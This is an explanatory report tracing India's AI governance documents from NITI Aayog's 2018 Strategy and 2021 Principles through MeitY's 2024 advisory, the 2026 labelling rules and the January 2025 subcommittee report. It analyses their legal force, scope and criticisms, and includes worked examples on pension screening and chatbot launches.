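# India's AI Governance Guidelines and the Policies That Came Before Them

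## Who makes AI policy in India, and what did NITI Aayog propose in 2018 and 2021?

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a non-binding framework for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) in India. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released them on 5 November 2025. Over the previous seven years, different parts of the government had issued strategies, principles and notices on the same subject.

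NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote a national AI strategy in 2018 and a set of principles for responsible AI in 2021. The government created it through a resolution of 1 January 2015, not an Act of Parliament (Cabinet Secretariat, 2015). It can advise but cannot make binding rules. The functions of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) include internet policy and administering the Information Technology Act of 2000, according to its *Client's/Citizens' Charter*. The Principal Scientific Adviser advises the Prime Minister and the cabinet on science and technology.

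The documents differ in legal force. A statute is an Act of Parliament and is legally binding. A rule is also binding, but only because a statute authorises the government to make it. For example, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* open by citing the sections of the Information Technology Act that authorise them. An advisory is a ministry's notice of how it interprets existing law or what it expects of companies. It cannot create a new legal duty by itself, though a company may hesitate to ignore the ministry that administers the law. A guideline is a recommendation.

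An intermediary is a service that stores or transmits other people's content, such as a social network or a search engine. Section 79 of the Act frees intermediaries from liability for that content if they meet certain conditions, a protection called the safe harbour (Indian Kanoon, *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*). According to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, the safe harbour dates to a 2008 amendment, after which the government issued rules on the care an intermediary must take to keep it.

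The main documents are these:

- June 2018: NITI Aayog publishes a national strategy for AI (the 2018 Strategy).
- February 2021: NITI Aayog publishes seven principles for responsible AI (the 2021 Principles). Part 2, on putting them into practice, follows in August.
- March 2024: MeitY issues an advisory on under-tested AI models on 1 March and replaces it on 15 March.
- January 2025: a government subcommittee publishes a report on AI governance for public comment.
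- November 2025: MeitY releases the India AI Governance Guidelines (the 2025 Guidelines).

### The 2018 Strategy

In the February 2018 budget speech, the finance minister told NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme to guide research and development. Four months later, NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a 115-page discussion paper with the slogan "AI for All". The slogan meant that India should put social benefit ahead of revenue when choosing uses of AI, then share what worked with other developing countries, serving as their "garage".

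NITI Aayog picked five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transport. It argued that the government has to lead in these fields because private companies will tend to invest too little when much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm that pays for the system. Agriculture was the main example, because a useful system there needs several technologies and cooperation among many parties.

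Five barriers stood in the way:

- few people with expertise in AI research or its application
- a lack of usable data
- high costs and low awareness
- weak privacy and security, including the absence of formal rules on making data anonymous
- little collaboration

One survey of LinkedIn profiles had found that only 386 of the world's 22,000 PhD-educated AI researchers were in India, and NITI Aayog's own conversations suggested that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious research. NITI Aayog therefore proposed two kinds of centre. Centres of Research Excellence would do basic research at leading institutes, and industry-led International Centres of Transformational AI would turn the results into products for the five sectors.

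The paper included no budget for its recommendations. NITI Aayog deliberately put off setting funding targets until it had consulted more widely, and called the recommendations "descriptive rather than prescriptive by design".

Its chapter on ethics, privacy and security runs to five pages. On fairness, NITI Aayog argued that algorithms are not neutral, since their data may carry existing biases, and suggested finding and reducing those biases for each use. On transparency, it wanted systems that can explain their decisions and saw little use in publishing code. On privacy, it backed a data protection law, rules for particular sectors and self-regulation. It also suggested an ethics council at each research centre and a consortium of these councils to define standard practice. The councils would have governed only the centres' work, so they would not have covered an AI system that a bank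 or police force bought elsewhere.

NITI Aayog was more specific about liability. It first said investigators should start responding to accidents as the airline industry does, by finding the component that failed and preventing a repeat. It then suggested a framework for deciding who is liable. If a hospital's diagnostic software missed a tumour, for example, strict liability would require the patient to show only that a defective product caused the harm. Under the negligence test that NITI Aayog preferred, the patient would also have to show that the developer took too little care. A developer that had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve the product would have a safe harbour limiting or removing its liability. (This differs from the safe harbour in section 79, which concerns other people's content.) If both the hospital and the developer were at fault, each would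 pay only its own share of the damages, so the patient would lose the developer's share if the developer were bankrupt. Nobody could sue over a loss that was speculative or only feared.

All of these ideas favour the defendant. A patient who knows little about the system bears the burden of proof, and NITI Aayog had observed a few pages earlier that hardly anyone understands how most AI systems get from input to result. The argument for the framework is that it rewards developers for careful testing, but someone must first decide what counts as careful testing.

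Within months, the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, argued in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* that safe harbours should wait until testing and quality standards existed. The paper, by Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, welcomed the Strategy as a step forward but made many criticisms. NITI Aayog had recommended sophisticated surveillance for smart cities, including social media monitoring, without insisting on legal limits. It had offered nothing on redress for people harmed by AI. It relied on self-regulation, although India lacked strong industry bodies to do the regulating. It had not singled out the most dangerous uses, required a human in the loop where safety or rights were at stake, or protected whistleblowers. The paper also objected that NITI Aayog had called India an "ideal test-bed" when the country had no comprehensive privacy law, and had released the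 Strategy without calling for public comment.

### The 2021 Principles

NITI Aayog returned to ethics two years later with its *Working Document* (2020), a set of slides for an expert consultation that July. The slides already contained the seven principles. The finished version, *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), appeared the following February. The World Economic Forum was a partner in the work, and NITI Aayog thanked experts including Balaraman Ravindran, who later chaired the committee that wrote the 2025 Guidelines.

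When NITI Aayog published its Principles in 2021, it could not enforce them and no longer led the government's work on AI. According to the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, confusion over whether NITI Aayog or MeitY was in charge had delayed the national AI programme. In September 2020, a committee under the Principal Scientific Adviser put MeitY in charge.

NITI Aayog started from cases of harm and sorted the risks into two groups. System considerations arise from the design or use of a particular system and affect the people who deal with it. There are seven:

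- whether anyone understands the system well enough to deploy it safely
- whether it can explain a given decision
- bias
- wrongful exclusion from services
- accountability
- privacy
- security

Societal considerations arise from the spread of AI in general. Among these, NITI Aayog discussed job losses and malicious psychological profiling. Its example of profiling was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved Facebook data on up to 87 million people, including 562,455 in India.

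In *Comments on the Working Document*, the Centre for Internet and Society's response to the July draft, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon found this division unclear because the wide deployment of AI can directly hurt particular people. NITI Aayog kept the division. In a smaller comment, they pointed out that the "user" of a predictive policing system is the police officer, not the person who suffers from its mistakes. Consistent with that comment, the final version replaced the draft's question about whether "users" could understand a decision with one about "relevant stakeholders", including the people the decision affects.

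The paper covers only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks that would ordinarily need a human expert. NITI Aayog set aside artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Nearly all the paper's cases concern systems that score, sort or recognise things, such as a recruitment tool that marked down women, a self-driving car that failed to identify a pedestrian, and a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. This limit became more important when ChatGPT came out 21 months later, because a general-purpose model that writes text on any subject fits the paper's scheme poorly.

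The 2021 Principles are:

1. Safety and reliability. A system should work as intended throughout its life, and people should have redress, care and compensation if it causes unexpected harm.
2. Equality. It should treat people alike when their circumstances are alike in the ways that matter to the decision.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination. It should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, for example religion, caste or sex, or unfairly shut people out of services. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should have an affordable way to complain.
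4. Privacy and security. Developers should protect the data they use for training and give access only to authorised people.
5. Transparency. They should record how the system works and open it to outside audit "to the extent possible".
6. Accountability. Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system answers for their own actions, and should assess its risks, arrange audits and provide a route for complaints.
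7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values. AI should promote such values and should not disturb social harmony.

The last principle is the weakest because NITI Aayog gave it a single sentence and did not explain which values count as positive or who would decide whether a system had disturbed harmony.

NITI Aayog had a firmer basis for its other principles, which it tied to the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law. Articles 15 and 16 forbid discrimination, and Article 15 also permits affirmative action for disadvantaged groups. Courts have read rights to healthcare and privacy into Article 21, which protects life and liberty. Article 38 directs the state to reduce inequality, and the Supreme Court has derived requirements of transparency and accountability from the Constitution as a whole. NITI Aayog also used the court's doctrine of constitutional morality,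 under which the Constitution's values prevail over majority opinion when the majority would infringe basic rights.

Mohandas and colleagues thought this was the draft's main achievement. They called the draft the first Indian policy document of its kind to refer to fundamental rights, whereas earlier ones had referred loosely to ethical AI. The approach is limited because most fundamental rights bind the state, so they constrain a government department much more than a private lender.

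### Part 2 and the fate of the oversight body

Satish and Syal (2021) proposed in *Approach Document for India*, the second part of NITI Aayog's paper, that regulatory requirements should grow with the potential for harm. Where the risk is low, companies would regulate themselves. Where it is unclear, regulators would test systems in sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and in controlled deployments. Where a system could violate fundamental rights or is very likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices mandatory. New legislation might come later, as high-risk uses matured. Meanwhile, existing regulators would remain responsible for their own sectors. The securities regulator had already told brokers and mutual funds in 2019 to report the AI systems they used.

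The government's other tasks were to fund research, open up its data, train officials and reform procurement. Satish and Syal emphasized procurement. Most AI systems in government projects were developed with private companies, so requiring responsible practices in public contracts would create demand for them without any new law.

NITI Aayog proposed that companies use the 2021 Principles as a starting point until standards existed, and check their work through internal ethics boards, self-assessment and outside audits. Universities would teach AI ethics and extend their research review boards to cover it. The government might also ask researchers seeking public funding to state their work's likely impact.

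Part 2 is weakest on measuring risk. The Observer Research Foundation observed that NITI Aayog had not defined a scale, whereas the European Commission's proposal of the same year sorted AI uses into risk levels. The foundation also found that Part 2 gave no way to bring systems already in use into compliance, such as the facial recognition that schools in Delhi and Tamil Nadu were using to take attendance. A regulator applying Part 2 to those schools would have had to decide without guidance how risky the systems were and how they should comply.

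NITI Aayog's July 2020 draft recommended that a research institution look after the principles. A second draft, the *Working Document* on enforcement, was open for comments until 15 January 2021. It proposed an "oversight body" with seven roles, including updating the principles, clarifying what counts as responsible behaviour, coordinating regulators and representing India abroad. The body, which the draft named the Council for Ethics and Technology, would only advise, because NITI Aayog thought existing regulators were best placed to enforce rules.

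Part 2 kept the Council, gave it a remit over the whole digital sector, and added seats for experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity. Satish and Syal said it should not become another layer of supervision that hampers innovation. The Council was still a proposal in August 2021. Part 2 dropped the draft's detailed model for ethical committees inside public bodies. These committees would have advised on whether to approve each AI system and been responsible for its adherence to the principles. Part 2 instead suggests more loosely that complex projects might have an expert advisory committee.

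### How far NITI Aayog met the 2018 criticism

In 2021, NITI Aayog addressed procedural criticisms of its 2018 Strategy. It released both drafts for public comment and included redress, which was absent in 2018, in three of the seven principles. Its risk-based approach also addressed the complaint that the Strategy had treated all uses of AI alike.

On other points, NITI Aayog's answer was partial or missing. Self-regulation remained the default for low-risk systems. A self-assessment guide at the back of Part 1 suggested human involvement in high-harm decisions but did not require it. The second draft had told ethical committees to ensure whistleblowers were protected, but NITI Aayog dropped that provision along with the model committees. The 2018 Strategy had taken a definite position on liability, which NITI Aayog now left for further research. None of the principles explicitly addresses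 state surveillance, and Part 1 cites the 1,100 cameras that monitored crowds at the 2019 Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage, as an example of AI in use. NITI Aayog also kept the idea of India as a test bed, although Mohandas and colleagues had warned again in 2020 that citizens could become guinea pigs.

### A worked example: screening for a pension

If a state government wanted software to screen applications for a widows' pension, the self-assessment guide would have the department convene a committee before buying anything. The committee, which would include social scientists as well as data experts, would estimate the harm a wrong refusal could do. The tender would then set fairness goals in terms of that harm and specify who corrects errors.

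The next step is testing, where a single accuracy figure can mislead. In a hypothetical example, 80,000 of 100,000 applicants are eligible, and the software decides 95 percent of cases correctly. Its 5,000 mistakes include 4,000 refusals of eligible widows. If 2,000 of those widows belong to a group of 10,000 eligible women in remote tribal districts, where records are poor, that group's refusal rate is 20 percent, compared with under 3 percent for all other eligible applicants. The principles of equality and non-discrimination would require the department to detect this disparity, so the guide recommends measuring error rates separately for different parts of the population.

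The department must also decide what happens when the software flags a claim. NITI Aayog offered the national health insurance scheme, which uses AI to detect fraud, as a model. When the system flags a case, the patient still gets treatment without delay, and only the payment to the hospital is held while state investigators look into the reasons for the flag. The tender for that system also tied part of the vendor's pay to the share of its flags that proved correct. A pension office that followed this example would let the software refer doubtful applications to an official but not reject any. The office would also give rejected applicants an explanation they could understand and a free way to appeal, and let outside auditors examine the system.

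Nothing obliged the state government to do any of this, because the 2018 Strategy was a discussion paper and both parts of the 2021 document were recommendations from a body without rule-making power. A widow whom the software turned away could not have enforced the 2021 Principles in court, though she could have relied on Article 14 or on a 1976 Supreme Court judgment, cited by Satish and Syal, that public authorities must give clear and explicit reasons for their orders.

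## What did the March 2024 advisory require, and what survived its withdrawal?

NITI Aayog had left enforcement to existing regulators, which for online content meant MeitY. Its Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules of 2021, or IT Rules, set out the care an intermediary must take to keep its safe harbour under section 79. From December 2023, the ministry sent large platforms notices applying these rules to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

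### Deepfakes, Gemini and the election

The December notice, issued on 26 December 2023, was about deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos of people. It followed a month of talks between the platforms and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state (a junior minister) at MeitY. The ministry told intermediaries to explain to users, clearly and precisely, what Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules prohibits, according to PIB's press release, *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*. The rule already covered misinformation and impersonation, so the notice was a reminder of an existing duty. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, a briefing by the law firm JSA, dates the notice to 23 December, but MeitY used 26 December when it referred to the notice in March.

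Then a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". The answer caused outrage in the government. Chandrasekhar called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke both the rules for intermediaries and criminal law, according to the Internet Governance Project, a US research group. The Hans India's *Relief for IT platforms!* noted that voting in a general election would start on 19 April, with results on 4 June.

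MeitY chose to send another notice, although it had slower options. It was preparing a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act, and had indicated that it might amend Rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models if the new Act took too long. The subcommittee on AI governance was also already at work.

### The first advisory, clause by clause

MeitY issued the first advisory on 1 March 2024. It was sent to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube, Twitter, Snapchat, Microsoft and LinkedIn, and ShareChat, according to MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024). Google was listed for Gemini, and Microsoft for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The advisory was still not on the ministry's website on 12 March, according to DataGuidance's *MeitY issues advisory on AI* (2024), so other companies had to find a copy elsewhere.

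The permission clause caused most of the trouble. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms* (2024), the full text of the notice, required companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". The clause covered large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as well as any "software(s) or algorithm(s)". Read literally, it would have applied to a new spam filter on trial.

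Besides getting permission, the company had to label the system's output as possibly wrong or unreliable, and MeitY suggested a "consent popup" to tell users this.

Another clause went beyond the IT Rules by requiring companies not to permit any bias or discrimination, or any threat to the integrity of the electoral process. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), pointed out that Rule 3(1)(b) does not list bias as unlawful content and that MeitY had not defined it. The lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, doubted that anyone could comply fully. Many Indian languages give nouns a gender, for example, so a model can produce gendered text where a user expects neutral text. Some biases also appear only after people start using a system. IPRMENTLAW, a legal blog, asked whether a true statement about a politician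 could count as a threat to the election.

MeitY advised intermediaries to mark any text, audio or video made with their tools that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake. The mark could be a label or a permanent identifier in the metadata (data stored with a file that describes it). It would show that the content came from the intermediary's system, or help identify the user and the "first originator" of the deepfake. Tripathy expected this to be slow and expensive, and noted that WhatsApp had already had technical trouble tracing the origin of messages. AZB & Partners said people can easily remove a watermark.

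The remaining, more routine clauses required companies to keep users from sharing unlawful content through AI tools and to explain in their terms of service what would happen to users who did. Companies had to comply immediately and report to MeitY within 15 days, by 16 March, on the action they had taken.

### Could an advisory create a licensing duty?

Founders were the first to object. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Others warned of a new "license-raj", a reference to the industrial permits Indian businesses needed for decades before the 1991 reforms. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a rushed attempt at AI regulation.

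Chandrasekhar defended the notice as consumer protection. He argued that platforms should tell people that a system was on trial and get their consent. Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* quotes him as saying that nobody could "escape accountability by apologising later". In a post on X on 4 March, he added that a platform whose AI produced unlawful content could face criminal liability and lose its safe harbour, and that it could reduce that risk by asking permission first, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms*. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, said that the notice was not binding.

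This defence is incomplete because nothing in the advisory protected a company with permission from prosecution, and a post on X could not add that protection. A company might have waited for approval and still faced the same liability if its chatbot defamed someone.

The critics had the better case on the narrower legal question of whether MeitY could require permission. Tripathy found nothing in the Information Technology Act that empowers MeitY to require a licence. JSA noted that the IT Rules let MeitY issue guidance and advisories to publishers, but doubted that this power extends to AI governance. It added that Indian courts have repeatedly held that advisories are not binding. The advisory's wording was also inconsistent. MeitY "advised" companies to comply with a list that said they "must" have permission, and the warning of prosecution applied to breaches of the Act and the Rules,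 not of the advisory.

Ignoring the advisory may have been risky for companies, because the safe harbour depends on due diligence and much of the advisory explained what MeitY took due diligence to mean. Tripathy thought that a company that disregarded this explanation might also breach the underlying rule. That argument is strong for the advisory's provisions on unlawful content, which the IT Rules address, but weak for its permission requirement, which the rules do not mention.

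MeitY later tried to give its advisories more force. In March 2026, its *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026) sought comments on a draft amendment that would make compliance with its advisories and clarifications a condition of the safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explained that no rule had previously linked the two, and that platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objected that the ministry would gain a sweeping power to bind companies through documents with no basis in law. The draft was still a proposal on 22 August 2026, when an official said that MeitY might bring the part on advisories into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

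### Who was covered, and what was "under-tested"?

The Internet Governance Project observed that the IT Rules do not explicitly include AI models in the definition of an intermediary. A social network is plainly an intermediary because it carries its users' posts, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. Tripathy nevertheless treated OpenAI's ChatGPT as an intermediary.

If the maker of a chatbot is not an intermediary, the due diligence rules do not apply to it, and it has no safe harbour to lose. Ordinary law would instead govern its liability for what the chatbot says. MeitY addressed its notice to "intermediaries or platforms", but neither the Act nor the Rules define a platform, so the extra word did not settle whether the notice covered developers who were not intermediaries. Those developers might still have been affected indirectly. Tripathy expected intermediaries to pass their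 obligations on by contract, for instance by demanding audits or compensation from the firms whose models they used.

MeitY also did not explain which models needed permission. Tripathy wrote that India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory by which a company could show that its model had passed, and the ministry had not described how to apply. "Under-testing" suggests a model still on trial, but the revised advisory changed it to "under-tested", which suggests one that has had too little testing. "Unreliable" is broader than either. IPRMENTLAW concluded that the clause seemed to apply to every AI system, because no chatbot maker could guarantee accurate answers.

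Chandrasekhar said on X that start-ups were exempt and that only "significant" platforms needed permission. Vaishnaw referred to significant social media intermediaries, an existing category in the IT Rules for those with at least 5 million registered users in India. But the advisory was addressed to all intermediaries and platforms. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that comments from a minister's personal account have doubtful legal status.

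An exemption based on size also fits poorly with the aim of preventing harm from unreliable models. The Internet Governance Project gave the example of Krutrim, an Indian chatbot whose early users found many errors and made-up claims in its answers. Krutrim drew far less attention than Gemini.

### The revised advisory

MeitY replaced the notice on Friday 15 March, a day before the reports were due. News outlets described this as a withdrawal. The replacement dropped the permission and reporting duties but kept most of the rest.

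| Subject | First advisory, 1 March | Revised advisory, 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Required for under-testing or unreliable models | Removed |
| Report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Removed |
| Label on possible errors | Required, together with permission | Kept, now the main condition for release |
| Pop-up for users | Suggested | Kept, with equivalent methods allowed |
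| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Kept |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaches Rule 3(1)(b) or the Act | Kept, with breaches of any other law added |
| Synthetic content | Label or metadata, with tracing to the first originator | Label or metadata kept, "first originator" removed, tracing of users who alter content added |

The labelling duty became more prominent. Under the new clause, quoted in Deccan Herald's *IT ministry removes requirement for govt permission* (2024), companies should offer under-tested or unreliable models in India "only after appropriately labelling" their possible errors. The clause also covers "further development on such models", so a company that adapted someone else's model would have to label its version too.

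Lawyers disagreed about some of the other changes. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) describes the metadata clause as extended from the first creator of a deepfake to anyone who later modifies it. MyInd found that the new text had dropped the "first originator" wording, and quoted a sentence about identifying a user who makes changes. The quotation supports MyInd on the wording, but JSA was right that the revised clause covers people the old one had not mentioned. The first advisory already warned that non-compliance could lead to prosecution under criminal law, although the IAPP thought MeitY had added this in the revision.

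*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treated the episode as evidence that the government could change course quickly. The government did quickly remove the duty with the least legal support. But in two weeks of criticism, critics had also objected to vague terms and uncertain scope, and MeitY changed very little on either. The new text still applied to all intermediaries and platforms, omitted the ministers' clarifications, and left "unreliable", "bias" and "platform" undefined.

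### The same chatbot on two dates

Suppose a company runs a messaging app with 20 million users in India and wants to add a chatbot it is still testing, which answers questions and generates images.

If the company launches its chatbot on 5 March, the text of the first advisory requires it to get permission first. The notice gives an email address but no application form, test or deadline for a decision. The company's lawyers can point out that the ministry calls the notice non-binding and that it sets no penalty for launching without permission. The company could therefore launch that day with a warning about errors, updated terms of service and a mark on each picture, then send its report by 16 March. If someone later used the chatbot to make a fake picture of a candidate, an opponent in court could cite the missing permission as a sign of carelessness.

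If the company launches on 20 March, it does not need permission or have to file a report. It should still warn users that answers may be wrong. A pop-up would be enough, but IPRMENTLAW could not tell whether a line of text near the chat box, as ChatGPT had, would count as an equivalent. The pictures still need a label or metadata. If a user alters a picture, the metadata should make it possible to identify that user or the computer used.

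On 5 March, a start-up with 50,000 users could rely on minister Chandrasekhar's post to avoid seeking permission, although the advisory's text did not exempt it. By 20 March, the permission requirement was gone, but the revised advisory still called for the start-up to label its chatbot. The minister's post was about the earlier advisory, which no longer applied.

### What became binding in 2026

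Two years later, MeitY turned part of the labelling clause into law by amending the IT Rules. The amendment, dated 10 February 2026 in MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), took effect on 20 February. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's summary of the 2025 Guidelines, lists the amended rules as the instrument for AI-generated and deepfake content. The rules are a binding exception to the Guidelines' general preference for voluntary measures.

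Intermediaries must ensure that AI-generated content has clear labels and traceable metadata, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt reduces 'unlawful' content removal deadline for social media firms* (2026). Those whose tools help create or spread synthetic content must also warn users that if they use the tools unlawfully, the company may have to reveal their identity to the victims, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order. The limit had been 36 hours, according to Human Rights Watch's *Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026). Bordoloi (2026) reported in *The 3-Hour Countdown* that a platform that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour.

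The 2024 clause let a company choose between a label and metadata, and it had no stated exemptions. The amendment requires both but exempts some content, so that users do not tire of labels and stop noticing them, according to Mondaq. The main difference is legal force, because MeitY made the amendment under the Act and could make loss of the safe harbour a consequence of non-compliance.

These duties concern the content a system produces. They do not include the other label from 2024, which warned that a model's answers might be wrong, or any requirement to ask the government before launching a model.

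## How did the subcommittee's January 2025 report build on the earlier work?

When MeitY issued the first advisory in March 2024, a subcommittee it had set up four months earlier was already studying how India should govern AI. The subcommittee worked under an advisory group chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, with members from several ministries. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, the group's job was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework".

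Accounts differ on when the group began. Slides by Balaraman Ravindran, a member, date it to September 2023. The US-India business forum USISPF gives 9 November in its *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY formed the subcommittee that day, so USISPF may have confused the group with the subcommittee.

Ravindran chaired the subcommittee. He heads the department of data science and AI and the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, an engineering institute in Chennai. The subcommittee's task was to find gaps in existing frameworks and recommend a comprehensive one, according to CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*. Hindustan Times had reported on the contents of the subcommittee's report in October 2024, three months before MeitY published it (Hindustan Times, 2025).

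Views on AI differed within the government in this period. Carnegie India (2024) found that MeitY favoured a light touch, while a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention". One official suggested that the March advisory came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. If so, the ministry's notices were at odds with its experts' views, but this is one official's account, and MeitY issued the advisory.

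Ravindran also connects the subcommittee to NITI Aayog, because he and his team at IIT Madras contributed to both parts of its 2021 paper, according to CeRAI. After his work on the subcommittee, he chaired the drafting committee for the 2025 Guidelines, and in April 2026 MeitY (2026) named him to its Technology and Policy Expert Committee. He has also sat on the central bank's committee on AI in finance and a MeitY committee on deepfakes. Ideas could have passed from one document to the next through him, but NITI Aayog consulted many experts, so the texts are better evidence of which ideas carried over.

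### Eight principles

The January 2025 report contains eight principles:

1. Transparency. People should get meaningful information about a system, which should be interpretable and explainable.
2. Accountability. Mechanisms should make clear who is responsible.
3. Safety, reliability and robustness. Regular monitoring should check that a system does what its makers specified.
4. Privacy and security. Developers should build in security from the design stage.
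5. Fairness and non-discrimination. Systems should not perpetuate bias.
6. Human-centred values and "do no harm". This covers ethical dilemmas and adverse outcomes.
7. Inclusive and sustainable innovation.
8. Digital-by-design governance. Regulators and companies should use technology to put the other principles into practice.

According to the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the subcommittee aimed to align its work with that of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), NITI Aayog and Nasscom, India's software industry association. The OECD's 2019 principles already covered transparency, accountability, safety, fairness, human-centred values and inclusive growth. NITI Aayog's 2021 principles included privacy. Only the subcommittee's eighth principle has no counterpart in either list.

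The Centre for Internet and Society was worried about that eighth principle, noting that the OECD's principles come from places with better internet access and higher literacy than India, where a digital-first approach to government could exclude many people. Dhirubhai Ambani University and RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) also objected to borrowing standards from the Global North. The subcommittee's use of NITI Aayog's work partly answers these objections, since NITI Aayog had derived its principles from the Indian Constitution.

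To apply the principles, the subcommittee proposed looking at a system's whole life, which it divided into development, deployment and diffusion. It also identified five kinds of actor: the people the data describes, those who provide the data, developers, deployers and end users. The Centre for Internet and Society noted that one person can have several of these roles. For instance, a doctor who enters their own data into a diagnostic app is the subject of the data, its provider and the end user. The Centre also wanted the scheme to cover people's rights and means of redress as well as the actors' duties.

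The subcommittee also proposed a techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into the design of technical systems so that compliance is partly automatic. According to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, the subcommittee saw limits in "command-and-control" regulation and looked to consent artefacts (digital records of a person's permission to use their data) as a model for tracing liability. For example, if someone made a fake video with an app built on another company's model, and the model, the app and the upload each left a traceable record, an investigator could see which company or person was responsible for what.

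Such records could also help the state find people. The Cell for Law and Technology at NLIU Bhopal, a law university, noted in *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the government could ask developers and deployers to trace "unlawful information" to prevent or investigate harms, crimes and security incidents. The subcommittee acknowledged that automated tools of this kind affect fundamental rights. The Cell replied that the key terms needed much more precise definitions, so that users could foresee when they might be liable.

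### What the subcommittee found in existing law

The subcommittee declined to define AI, reasoning that a rigid definition would not suit future technology. In its gap analysis, it examined whether existing laws, if properly enforced, could deal with problems including deepfakes, cybersecurity threats, and bias and discrimination. It listed criminal and civil laws that could already apply to people who make or spread malicious deepfakes. It found cybersecurity laws and institutions in place, but warned that compliance would have to improve because AI lets people without technical training carry out sophisticated attacks.

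Copyright was a harder issue because the subcommittee read the Copyright Act's exception for research as "extremely narrow", excluding both commercial research and not-for-profit research by institutions. On that reading, a start-up that trained a model on Indian novels without permission would probably infringe copyright. The Centre for Internet and Society thought this conclusion was premature. It argued that training does not use a work for its expression, and that India's fair dealing provision is more open-ended than the subcommittee supposed. It said lawmakers should work on suitable exceptions if India wanted its own large models.

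The subcommittee also considered the safe harbour, which had caused confusion in March 2024. According to Hindustan Times, it noted that companies that provide or deploy AI systems cannot claim this protection by default, because in many cases they "select or modify the content". An intermediary that does so loses its protection. The observation was not a recommendation, but it adds to the doubt about whether chatbot makers had this protection in the first place.

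*India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (Sridhar, 2025) describes how the subcommittee compared two ways to regulate AI. Under entity-based regulation, a company needs a licence or authorisation. Under activity-based regulation, the rules depend on the sector where a system is used, so a bank's credit-scoring software and a hospital's diagnostic software face different requirements, whoever made them. The subcommittee preferred to begin with activity-based regulation because it considered this approach better suited to reducing harm. NITI Aayog had also favoured the sectoral approach in 2021, while the permission requirement in the first advisory was much closer to licensing.

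### The six recommendations

The subcommittee first recommended an inter-ministerial committee to coordinate AI governance, because departments and regulators had been examining AI separately. The committee would be permanent, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. The Principal Scientific Adviser could head it, and it would include members from industry and academia. Its closest forerunner is the Council for Ethics and Technology, which NITI Aayog proposed in 2021. The Council would also have coordinated regulators and brought in outside experts, but its main subject was ethics rather than getting the whole government to act together on AI.

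A technical secretariat inside MeitY would support the committee. Officials on loan from other departments, outside recruits, young professionals and consultants would study India's AI industry and develop ways to measure accountability. NITI Aayog had proposed no exact equivalent, though its Council would have done some of the same work.

The secretariat would run a database of AI incidents, including malfunctions, discriminatory outcomes, privacy violations and physical safety problems. Public bodies would have to report incidents from the start, while private companies would only be encouraged to. Reports would be confidential, and the purpose would be reducing harm, "not fault finding". Hindustan Times noted that NITI Aayog had made a similar recommendation in 2021. The idea also resembles the 2018 Strategy's suggestion that accident investigators follow the airline industry's example.

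Fourth, the subcommittee recommended that the secretariat seek voluntary commitments from industry. Companies might publish regular transparency reports, have qualified outsiders review their systems, and do red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The subcommittee wanted baseline commitments for highly capable or widely used systems. NITI Aayog had also relied on self-regulation, but mainly for low-risk uses. Like NITI Aayog, the subcommittee left room for binding rules for particular sectors or levels of risk, according to the Independent Directors Databank (2025).

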